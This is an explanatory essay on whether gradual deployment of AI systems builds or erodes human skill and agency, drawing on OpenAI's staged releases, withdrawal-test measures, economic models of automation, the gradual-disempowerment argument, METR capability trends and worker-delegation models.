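# How gradual deployment of AI systems affects human skill and agency

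## What gradual deployment is and how its effect on skill can be measured

Gradual deployment means making artificial intelligence (AI) available in steps over time. A developer may release increasingly strong systems, an employer may extend a tool from team to team, or one person may use a tool for more and more tasks. Developers defend the practice partly by claiming that, given time, humans and AI systems develop together. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in 2023 that a gradual transition "allows for society and AI to co-evolve". In *Our principles* (April 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time", and promised that AI will give people "more capability and agency".

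People who get AI gradually might become more capable, and they might also become unable to work without it. They might keep or lose control of their own work and decisions. People disagree about which of these is happening partly because they use the word "skill" for different measurements.

### Where the claim comes from

Under a policy it calls *iterative deployment*, OpenAI releases successively stronger systems to the public and learns from each release. The practice goes back to GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company at first published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In an update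 to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company explained that it wanted to give people "time to assess the properties of these models" and to evaluate the effects of each stage. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of such models, lists "time for society to adapt" among the things OpenAI hoped to gain.

OpenAI learned about GPT-2 during the nine months of its staged release. It reported in November 2019 that readers gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, and that its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output. In February, the company had also written that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online, but the November report contains no test of whether anyone had acquired this skill. GPT-2 is therefore decent evidence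 that a developer can learn from a staged release, but it doesn't show whether the public can.

OpenAI's account of this history has changed. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, the company linked its caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief that very capable AI would arrive in one sudden moment, and iterative deployment to a newer belief that such AI arrives step by step. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its past. The 2019 update, which Brundage co-wrote, does describe a release in steps with time to learn between them.

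The idea that people and their tools develop together is older still. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) treated a trained person and their tools, language and methods as a single system, and argued that the mind learns "by steps" and never by large leaps. His research strategy was to make the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the next.

### Releases, rollouts and personal use

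A developer's releases, an organisation's rollout and one person's use can all be gradual, and they run at different speeds. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines gradual release by a developer as releasing a system in stages to allow time to monitor misuse and study harms. In an organisation, a call centre might give an AI assistant to one team in March and to the next in June. Researchers call this a *staggered rollout* and like it because they can compare the teams that have the assistant with those still waiting. A single person might start by having a chatbot correct the grammar of an email, later let it write the draft, and eventually let it answer emails itself.

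Gradual releases do not guarantee gradual exposure. Someone who opens a chatbot for the first time in December 2026 skips every earlier version and starts with the current one. People's habits can also change more slowly than the models do. In an August 2026 interview, transcribed in Chinese in 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), OpenAI's head, Altman, admitted that he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software business soon after its release in 2023. It did not, because companies kept buying from the same suppliers and people kept wanting to use their tools in the familiar way. Altman himself still clicked through email and kept a to-do list by hand, much as he had twenty years before, despite having Codex, OpenAI's own agent for coding and computer work.

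Evidence about one of these processes therefore does not necessarily apply to another. A staggered rollout in a call centre compares workers who have the tool with workers who do not have it yet. It cannot compare gradual public release with sudden release, because the same products are on sale to both groups. An experiment that follows individuals for four weeks cannot show what happens to a firm that stops hiring beginners. A profession can also lose a skill while all its current members keep it, if newcomers never learn it.

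### What has to be true

For co-evolution to leave people more capable and still in charge, four premises have to hold.

1. Steps leave time to learn. OpenAI promised in 2023 that people and institutions would have time to understand the systems and adapt. The gap between steps then has to be longer than the learning takes, and developers do not fully control the gap. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, and the model's weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted version opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks at the least and sometimes years.

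2. People use that time to build skill. Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that early versions let people "form intuitions" about the technology. Time alone does not bring this about, since a person can also spend three years with a chatbot practising less and less. Rosen (2026), in *Is AI making us dumber?*, reports that AI can weaken learning when it replaces effort, and that tools which guide the user may preserve skill.

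3. Systems improve from what people do with them. OpenAI's phrase in 2023 was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". A good deal depends on what improves. A system can become safer, or better at finishing the job for its user, without becoming any better at teaching the user to do the job.

4. People keep the power to change course. OpenAI wrote of people working out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), Altman said in August that people should "deeply control the future". In practice this power includes being able to switch a system off, or go back to an older one, and still get the work done.

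The premises are connected. A system that learns from its users to do more of a task leaves them less of it to practise. If they stop practising for long enough, nobody will be able to do the work while the system is off, so people will have the formal power to change course but be unable to use it.

### Skill, dependence and agency

*Skill* here means *unassisted performance*, how well a person does a task without the AI. *Assisted performance* is how well the same person does it with the AI available. This definition of skill fits the worry about dependence, which is about unassisted performance, though someone who thinks operating the AI is itself the skill worth having will object to it.

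*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person once had. An experienced radiologist who stops reading scans unaided is at risk of it. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, dates the concern to the factory machinery of the late nineteenth century, and Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, credits the modern thesis to Harry Braverman's 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work through which people normally learn it. A trainee radiologist who never starts reading scans unaided is at risk of never-skilling, which a test that measures only decline will not detect.

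Both can begin with *cognitive offloading*, which means handing a mental task to an external tool. Most offloading, such as writing a shopping list, is harmless. It becomes *dependence* when a person or organisation can no longer give up the tool without serious difficulty or loss.

*Agency* is the capacity to set one's own goals, judge the options and act effectively on that judgement. A person can lose skill and still have agency. Suppose a sales manager who used to build the monthly forecast gives the job to an analyst. After three years the manager is slow at forecasting and makes beginner's mistakes. The manager still has agency, having chosen to delegate, because they decide what the forecast is for, notice when a figure looks wrong, and could take the work back after a fortnight of practice. If they could no longer tell a good forecast from a bad one and signed whatever arrived, they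 would have lost most of their agency, even with the same job title and formal authority. The same applies if an AI system does the analyst's job.

In this example, it matters who chooses to give up the skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes the information scientist Kevin Crowston, who hopes people will reflect on which skills they want to maintain and which they are willing to outsource. Belshaw likewise emphasizes who gets to decide that a skill has lost its value. A worker whose employer makes that decision may lose the same ability as the manager, and with it some say over the work.

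AI *augments* people when it extends what they can do while they still direct the work. It *replaces* them when it does the work or makes the decision instead. OpenAI has promised augmentation. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) says the company will build AI that serves people's own choices and does not "replace human judgment about what matters". That promise is about agency, and people can lose skill even if OpenAI keeps it. Engelbart imagined an architect who tries out layouts while a computer "clerk" draws the excavation and calculates when a window will throw glare onto the road. This is clearly augmentation, because the architect directs everything, but after some years the architect would probably be worse at working out sun angles by hand.

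### Three measures of a change in skill

The basic way to study skill is the *withdrawal test*, in which researchers let people use AI for a while, take it away, and measure how well they perform. Ideally, the researchers also compare them with people who never had it. The following invented scores are for two similar groups that take the same test at the start and again some months later.

| Group | Start, without AI | Later, with AI | Later, without AI |
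|---|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 50 | – | 60 |
| Used AI | 50 | 80 | 52 |

Three different numbers describe the people who used AI.

- The fall on removal is 80 − 52 = 28 points.
- The effect on skill is 52 − 60 = −8 points, the gap between their unassisted score and that of people who never had the AI.
- The change over time is 52 − 50 = +2 points, the gap between their unassisted score now and at the start.

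The effect is the AI group's gain minus the comparison group's gain. The comparison group gained 10 points from ordinary practice and the AI group gained 2, so the effect is 2 − 10 = −8 points.

The 28-point fall in workers' scores when AI is removed mostly reflects how good the tool is. The headline "Workers lose 28 points when AI disappears" would be accurate but misleading, because these workers never had those 28 points of skill without AI. If the next model raises the assisted score to 95, the fall grows to 43 points even though the users' unassisted score stays at 52. The fall can be just as large among people who have learned a lot. If they score 98 with AI and 70 without it, the fall is again 28 points, yet they are 10 points ahead of the comparison group. The fall is still relevant to dependence because it measures how much performance drops immediately in an outage.

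The change of +2 is misleading in the opposite direction. A company that tests its staff before and after introducing AI, with no comparison group, will correctly report that they improved, but they improved only a fifth as much as they would have without AI.

The right figure for the effect of AI on skill is −8, but that figure could reflect either reduced learning or deskilling. In the example, nobody is worse than at the start, but the people with AI learned less than they would have without it, which is a mild form of never-skilling. If both groups were instead experts who began at 80, and those without AI stayed at 80 while those with AI fell to 72, the effect would still be −8, but it would be deskilling. The remedies differ, since experts may need regular practice without the tool and beginners may need to learn the task before they start using the tool.

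Ordinary wording blurs these distinctions. Communications of the ACM describes a study of endoscopists who "performed worse if access to the technology suddenly disappeared", which could mean either a drop when the tool is removed or a loss of skill. Employers tend to look at a different measure, the assisted score minus the comparison group's score, which here is 80 − 60 = +20. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, points out that such gains can make a tool worth using without showing whether the person has become more capable. The 20-point gain may well be worth the 8-point loss, particularly in a job where the tool is always available and rarely wrong.

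The choice of measure now matters for policy. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. In a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits can rise over time as confidence in safety measures increases and "as human capabilities grow". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI favours measuring AI capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Human capability needs a measure as well. In the invented example, it has grown by 30 points if people are tested with the tool and by 2 if they are tested without it, and it is 8 points lower than it would have been without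 AI.

A withdrawal test also has weaknesses. If people chose whether to use AI, the two groups probably differed from the start, and the −8 may reflect that difference. Random assignment solves this problem, and a well-run staggered rollout reduces it. The result also depends on the test's timing. A test on the first day without the tool partly measures how out of practice people are, whereas a test a month later shows how much skill returns with practice, which is more informative about dependence. None of these scores measures agency, so researchers also have to look at other behaviour, such as whether people catch mistakes in convincing AI answers and whether they then overrule the AI.

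## Arguments about whether a slower pace helps people adapt

A slower pace helps people only if they can do something useful with the extra time. Economists have analyzed one such case in detail, in which a machine takes over someone's job and the person needs years to move into another. They find that slowing the change often does more good than harm, but their reasons only partly apply to AI and skill.

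### The economic case for a slower shock

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models an economy of "islands", each representing one kind of job. People do all the work until a technology arrives that can do the work of some islands, such as data entry or welding. The technology gets cheaper every year, and wages on those islands fall with its price, because no employer will pay a clerk more than the machine costs. Workers can move to an unaffected island, where wages are rising, but only at a fixed rate that reflects how long it takes to find a new job or learn the skills for it.

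The harm to workers comes from this slow exit. If they leave at a rate α per year, the share remaining after t years is e^(−αt). Lehr and Restrepo put α at 2.7% for Americans in routine jobs, so about three-quarters of them would still be there after ten years, ignoring retirement. If a technology becomes cheap within five years, nearly all of them face its full effect, whereas more than half will have left if it takes thirty years.

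A government can slow adoption by taxing the technology. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax at each date is

τ = Σ (ℓw / m) × (χ / χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ln w / ∂ln k)

The sum runs over all jobs. For each job, ℓw is the total wages paid and m is total spending on the technology. The middle bracket compares χ, the value to society of one more dollar for a worker in that job, with the average value χ̄. This bracket is large when these workers have become much poorer than everyone else. The last bracket is the percentage by which the job's wage falls when use of the technology, k, rises by 1%. Early on, many workers are stuck in these jobs and short of money, so the tax is positive. As they leave, fewer people benefit from the higher wages that the tax brings, and in the long run the best tax is zero.

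A small tax on the machine reduces the economy's output by almost nothing, because it deters only uses that were barely profitable. It also slightly raises the earnings of workers who are still stuck in the affected jobs.

Lehr and Restrepo fit the model to the automation of clerical, sales, production and transport jobs in the United States from the mid-1980s. People who held such jobs in 1985 had 16% slower wage growth by 2007 than comparable workers. In the model, automation without a tax makes the affected workers 1% to 3% worse off over their lifetimes and everyone else about 8% better off. The best tax on automation is 7.5% to 10% over the first decade and then shrinks, reaching 1% by 2020 in the scenario where it fades fastest. It makes the affected workers better off by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points. These welfare figures are less certain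 than the wage figures because there is no reliable evidence on how much the affected households cut their spending, so Lehr and Restrepo had to model it.

Advance warning is also valuable. If workers can save, the best policy keeps the technology out almost entirely for about five years, which Lehr and Restrepo compare to announcing it and promising to deploy it gradually from the sixth year. But protection gives people less reason to leave. When workers in the model can choose how hard they try to move, the tax has to fade faster, and in some versions it becomes a subsidy by 2020.

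Despite their paper's title, Lehr and Restrepo find that slower technical progress reduces welfare, by 0.42% in a simulation where technology improves 50% more slowly and there is no tax. Slower progress makes every machine more expensive, including the very useful ones, and raises no revenue to share out. With the best tax in place, faster progress is always better, because the government can use the tax to reproduce the slower path.

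This weakens the case for using iterative deployment to protect workers. Holding back a model is more like slowing progress than levying a tax, because it raises no revenue and the people who would have gained from the model go without. The comparison is loose, though, because the estimate comes from office and factory automation that began forty years ago and leaves out the safety reasons for holding a model back.

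In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) argue that even a government that does not care about inequality has a reason to slow automation. The gains from automation come late, because output rises only as displaced workers settle into new jobs. These workers are poor now, expect to earn more later and cannot borrow against those earnings, so a dollar this year is worth much more to them than a dollar in ten years. Firms ignore this and weigh present costs against future gains as their shareholders would, so they automate too fast.

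As in *Optimal Gradualism*, the remedy is to slow automation while workers are moving and stop intervening afterwards. In Beraja and Zorzi's simulations, this is worth about 4% of consumption, or about 6% if the government also values equality. Paying each displaced worker $10,000 achieves less, because the money does little for people who are still short of cash some years later.

Neither model includes workers who stay in their jobs and get worse at them. Lehr and Restrepo give every worker one unit of labour for life, regardless of the work they have done, and consider only technologies that replace workers. Beraja and Zorzi do include a loss of skill, but it happens once, when a worker changes occupation and some of their knowledge stops being useful. Time can therefore only help in these models, because more people have moved with each year that passes.

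The economic case for a slower pace supports giving people warning and time to prepare. It gives much less support to the idea that people stay capable because they take up a tool gradually, since using the tool can itself wear down their skills. Delaying the tool by a year gives people another year of practice, whereas slowly increasing its use after it arrives may mean they practise a little less every month.

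### Speed limits outside the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think that nobody has to slow AI down on purpose, because society already slows its spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish four things that people often confuse: inventing new AI methods, building products from them, deciding to use a product, and the spread of that use through society. The last two depend on how fast people and organisations can change their habits, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve very quickly.

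Safety concerns are one reason AI is deployed slowly. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this are a good reason for hospitals and regulators to take their time.

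Organisations also slow the adoption of new technology. Electric power was available for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because factories first had to change their floor plans, management and hiring. This is probably the essay's best example of people and technology developing together. Factories spent those decades learning, and workers ended up with more autonomy than before.

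But the constraints that slow AI adoption affect organisations much more than individuals. A hospital needs regulatory approval and a factory needs a new layout before adopting AI, while a student can use it right away in a browser. If AI erodes skills through individual use, it can do so long before the economy has reorganised around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can have access to AI without using it much. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This is a fair point about average use, though a small group could still be using it very heavily.

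If AI spreads slowly, a society still has to decide how to use the time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They argue for using it alongside controls on developers, because such controls become harder to maintain as more companies can build advanced systems. They describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society assesses the risks, works out responses that avoid, block or repair the harm, puts them into practice and starts again.

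A hospital might go through this cycle with the skill of reading scans. It notices that its trainees struggle when the AI is down, introduces a weekly session without the AI, and tests a year later whether this worked. If the hospital has replaced the AI twice in that year, some of what it learned is out of date, such as which errors the old system tended to make. The weekly session is still useful, because practising without AI doesn't depend on which AI the hospital uses. Responses that don't depend on a particular system are the most likely to remain useful when AI systems change quickly.

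### The argument that gradual change is itself dangerous

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if AI advances in small steps, people could permanently lose influence over their own societies. The paper covers economies, states and cultures rather than individual skill. If its argument is right, people as a group could still have less and less control even when the pace is slow enough for every individual to adapt.

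Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who are willing to carry out orders. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Voting and consumer choice also keep institutions in line, but they think the need for human labour matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it missing. The closest example they give of a government without this need is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income, depends less on its citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore them.

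The claim is plausible, but the evidence supports only part of it, and the argument works only if that part is large. Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Retired people do little paid work, and many governments treat them fairly well. But they vote and live among relatives who work, so their treatment does not show what would happen if hardly anyone's labour was needed.

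The next claim is that AI gradually removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete in nearly all mental work, including deciding what to do next. Their view differs from the economists' assumption in *Optimal Gradualism*, where the tax can fall to zero because everyone eventually reaches an island that the technology hasn't affected. If AI reaches every island, people have nowhere to move, and a slower pace only postpones the problem.

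Narayanan and Kapoor expect some work to remain for people. They argue that when a task becomes cheap to automate, it also loses value, and people turn to work that is not yet automated. A growing share of that work, they predict, will be controlling AI systems. This is a reasonable reading of economic history, but controlling an AI system takes enough skill to recognise when it is wrong, so their optimistic forecast depends on people keeping or acquiring that skill.

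Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", through which human skill could shrink before AI is good enough to replace it. If firms and students expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to spend money or years learning it. With fewer capable people, automation looks more necessary, which makes the takeover they expected more likely. A gradual and well-publicised rollout could make this worse by giving people time to decide that training isn't worth it. Advance warning has the same effect in Lehr and Restrepo's model, but there workers are right to leave early.

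The last claim is that no single step provokes enough resistance to stop the process. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from rivals. Meanwhile services improve and incomes may rise, so people can lose influence while feeling better off.

People do resist when something visibly fails. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a sign that societies can regulate dangerous uses as they arise. The example is good evidence about crashes but weaker evidence about gradual declines without one, such as when a ministry's officials approve AI-drafted rules that they understand a little less each year.

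Another objection is that people could ask their own AI systems to warn them and defend their interests. If those systems were trustworthy, they would make people much harder to disempower by accident. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their possible remedies, but they doubt that awareness is enough, because everyone may see the problem and still have too much to lose by acting alone.

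They also expect remedies in one area to cause trouble in another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People can buy what they need, but they depend on the government's payments while it no longer depends on their work. The tax in *Optimal Gradualism* also funds equal payments to households, but it is temporary and set at 10% or less, so the payments don't make anyone dependent on the state. The worry would be serious if such payments became most people's main income.

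*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a chain of incentives that each look realistic, but it does not estimate how strong they are or how fast they work. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as an open research question. Their argument does show that a change is not safe just because it is gradual. But it gives no reason to prefer a sudden change, and most of the remedies they propose, from new democratic procedures to international agreements, would take years to build.

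### How gradual deployment is now

These arguments all assume that something about AI moves slowly or in small steps. Capability, release and use have moved at very different speeds.

Capability is the fastest of the three. The evaluation organisation METR measures it by time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

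The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

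Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the recent acceleration is mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest tests, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. For now, people have more time to adapt in work that depends on judgement than in work with checkable answers.

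GPT-2's staged releases took nine months, usually with three months between stages. At the present rate, the time horizon would nearly double in three months and grow almost sixfold in nine. If the trend held for the three years of an apprenticeship, which is uncertain, the time horizon would double ten times, a thousandfold increase. Someone planning that apprenticeship today has very little idea what AI will be able to do by the end of it, which is a serious problem for the premise that releasing AI in steps gives people time to learn.

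AI releases now reach far more people than they did in GPT-2's time. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from September 2026, reports 1.2 billion. The audience has grown about twelvefold in three years, though only by about half in the last year. Even when a developer releases models in steps, each new model can reach all these people on the day it comes out.

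Regular use at work has grown much more slowly than the time horizon. Gallup's running survey of American employees found that 10% used AI daily in their jobs in August 2025 (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*), 13% in February 2026 (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*) and 16% in August 2026 (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*). Daily use has risen by three percentage points every half-year, while the time horizon has roughly tripled over the same interval.

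Organisations have changed even less than their employees' habits. In August 2026, 49% of employees told Gallup that their employer had integrated AI in some way, but only 26% had heard a clear plan for doing so. In May, 14% of people whose employers had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Judging by the share with a clear plan, most employers have hardly begun the cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe.

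The change has been slow on average but fast for a minority of workers. Daily use is 44% in the technology industry and 29% in finance. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, found that 55% of workers do not use AI regularly. Another 9% say it saves them at least eight hours a week, and they account for over half of all the hours saved. Any early effects on skill, good or bad, are most likely to appear in this group.

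About 47% of American employees use AI at work less than a few times a year or not at all. Slow diffusion protects their existing skills for now, because they still practise them unaided. But the systems keep improving in the meantime, and when these employees start using them, they will lack their colleagues' experience of how earlier systems went wrong.

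## Models of one worker who learns by practice and forgets by delegating

The economic models of slower AI deployment assume that workers who stay in their jobs never get worse at them. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) drops that assumption and models a single worker who learns by practising and forgets by delegating. In this model, a worker who knows exactly how much skill they will lose by using AI may still choose to use it, and may end up less productive than before.

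### Output, skill and the choice to delegate

The worker hands a share u of the work to AI, between 0 and 1. Without AI, output simply equals skill, S. With AI, output is

p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first term is the work the person still does, and the second is what AI contributes. Within the second term, α is the same for every user, and βS grows with the user's expertise. γ represents the diminishing returns to delegation, which arise because people hand over the easiest tasks first. When people draft reports from a template, α is high and β is low, so a senior partner gets little more out of the tool than a first-year associate. In client strategy, α is low and β is high, so the senior partner gets much more. These parameters describe how people work with the tool, so the same language model can have a different α and β in two offices.

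Skill changes over time according to

dS/dt = κ·Smax·(1 − u) − κS

Here Smax is the worker's potential skill and κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. If AI usage u stays constant, skill settles at Smax(1 − u), so an analyst who delegates half of their work ends up with half of their potential skill. Caosun and Aral motivate this equation with experiments in which people do worse once the AI is gone, but they choose its parameter values for illustration.

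Finally, someone chooses u to maximize total future output, discounted at a rate δ. At δ = 0.1 per year, output ten years from now counts about 37% as much as output today.

### Why an informed person accepts the loss

The simplest case is β = 1, where skill is worth the same however much the worker delegates. In this example, γ = 1, κ = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and Smax = 1, and the worker starts at full skill, producing 1 a year.

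The first small amount of delegation adds output at a rate of α and reduces skill at a rate of 0.3 a year. One unit of skill is worth 1/(δ + κ) = 2.5 units of output in total, because its benefit fades at rate κ and the worker discounts it at rate δ. The lost skill is therefore worth 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, so the worker adopts AI once α exceeds 0.75. The best level of usage is then u = (α − 0.75)/2.

In the long run, each unit of delegation reduces skill by a full unit. The worker counts only 0.75 of this loss because it builds up slowly and most of it comes later. Long-run output is below 1, which Caosun and Aral call *steady-state loss*, unless α exceeds 1.25.

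| α | Share delegated | Output at first | Final skill | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.125 | 1.11 | 0.875 | 0.98 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1.50 | 0.375 | 1.42 | 0.625 | 1.05 |
| 2.00 | 0.625 | 1.86 | 0.375 | 1.23 |

At α = 1, output jumps to 1.11, stays above its old level for almost seven years and then falls to 0.98. The discounted total is 10.16, against 10 without AI, so adopting is the better choice. Even a worker who did not discount the future would be ahead in total output for about the first 27 years, most of a career. Warning such a worker about skill loss would change nothing, because they have already taken it into account.

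Final output drops by only 1.6%, the worst outcome for any α in this case. But the size of the loss depends heavily on γ. Caosun and Aral use γ = 0.15 elsewhere in the paper, and with that value a worker with α = 1 would delegate 83% of the work, keep a sixth of their skill and have a final output of 0.90. The model is therefore much better for showing that such a loss can happen than for predicting its size.

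### Five regimes

Varying α and β gives five possible outcomes.

| Regime | Use of AI | Long-run result compared with no AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Same | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| II | Part of the work | Worse | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting |
| III | All of the work | Worse | Customer service scripts |
| IV | Part of the work | Better | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
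| V | All of the work | Better | Data entry, template letters |

Caosun and Aral guessed at the examples, since nobody can observe α or β directly. They suggest a rough test for β. If experienced people use a tool more than beginners do for the same task, it probably rewards expertise. They also estimated β from how much judgement an occupation requires. Weaker workers gained more in three published experiments and stronger workers gained more in two, and the estimates told these two sets of experiments apart. This modestly supports distinguishing α from β, but it doesn't test whether anybody's skill declines.

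Employers can move a job between regimes by changing how people work. If law associates write their own analysis before seeing the AI's, α falls and β rises, because the result depends more on what the associate knows. This reduces current output somewhat, so it appeals least to managers who need results this quarter.

### When it becomes a trap

In this model, a worker who chooses how much to use AI can't end up worse off over a lifetime than they would have been without it, because they could always have refused it. Caosun and Aral call an outcome a trap only when the worker's lifetime total, discounted at the worker's own rate, is lower than it would have been without AI. This can happen in two ways.

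A manager who expects to stay for three years is impatient, with a discount rate of about 0.33. In the worked case with α = 1, this manager would have the worker delegate 26% of the work instead of 12.5%. Skill then falls to 0.74 and output to 0.93, with most of the damage appearing after the manager has left. The worker's lifetime total is 9.97, just below the 10 they would have had without AI.

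Skill may also be worth something outside the job, for example in side projects or in finding another employer. A firm has no reason to count this value. Even if the manager is as patient as the worker, the worked case becomes a trap once skill is worth about a sixth as much outside the job as inside. Engineers in a city with many employers have more outside value to protect than engineers in a company town, and they can resist more easily because they can leave.

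A worker can use AI too much and still end up better off than with no AI. In Caosun and Aral's example of the impatient manager (α = 0.8, β = 1.3), the worker's skill ends up 14% lower than the worker would have chosen. But under their equations the worker's lifetime total is about 10.07, slightly better than with no AI.

### Why experts and novices can diverge

When β is above 1, skilled workers delegate more. If they lose skill, the tool becomes less useful to them and they go back to practising, so workers with the same potential end up at the same level. When β is below 1, the least skilled delegate most and lose skill, which makes delegation more attractive. If this feedback is strong enough, novices end up with no skill, while experts, who gain little from the tool, keep practising and reach their full potential.

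Caosun and Aral illustrate this with β = 0.3, α = 2.5, γ = 1, κ = δ = 0.1 and a potential of 5. Skill that starts below about 1.67 falls to zero, and skill that starts above it rises to 5.

This example has a problem, at least in the April 2026 version of the paper, which has since been revised. The threshold of 1.67 matches a user who ignores the effect of delegation on future skill, whereas the rest of the paper is about people who take that effect into account. With these numbers, a complete beginner gets a discounted total of 25 from practising without AI and 15 from delegating everything, so an informed beginner would practise. Delegating everything beats practising only at discount rates above about 0.23. The example therefore fits short-sighted users and three-year managers, but not the patient, well-informed worker of the earlier sections.

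### Effort and unreliable help

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, reach a similar result with a model in which the worker chooses how much effort to make. Total input is x = e + h(s, a), where e is effort, s is skill, a is the level of AI assistance, and h increases with both s and a. Output has diminishing returns, so there is some input x* beyond which more effort isn't worthwhile for the worker. The worker therefore chooses effort x* − h(s, a), or none if h(s, a) already exceeds x*. If skill is fixed, better AI reduces effort and never reduces output.

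The result changes once skill depends on effort. In Aouad and colleagues' model, workers move up skill levels faster the harder they try, and fall back at a constant rate. In an invented example, beginners write 4 reports a week, experts write 6, and three-quarters of the staff are experts, so the average is 5.5. A new AI tool raises experts' output to 8, but beginners still write 4 because they reduce their effort by just enough to offset the tool's help. As beginners try less, fewer of them become experts, and the share of experts falls to a fifth. The average drops to 4.8, even though output has not fallen at either skill level.

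This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. It happens only when effort matters a lot for learning and skill fades quickly, so it is more likely for a programming library someone has just learned than for basic arithmetic. It can also be temporary, because a tool that keeps improving eventually raises what beginners produce without any effort, and the average recovers. Aouad and colleagues prove that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large, but they do so by choosing suitable functions, so the proof is little guide to its likely size.

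The second mechanism lowers output without any loss of skill. Suppose a finished task is worth 1 to a worker, the effort of doing it all by hand subtracts 0.3 from that, and an AI tool works 80% of the time. The worker has to decide how much to do before knowing whether the tool has worked. Without AI, the worker does everything and output is 1. If the tool can do half the task, the worker does the other half, and average output is 0.9. If the tool can do the whole task, the worker does nothing, and average output is 0.8. Output falls as the AI improves, but the worker is better off each time, because output minus effort rises from 0.7 to 0.75 to 0.8.

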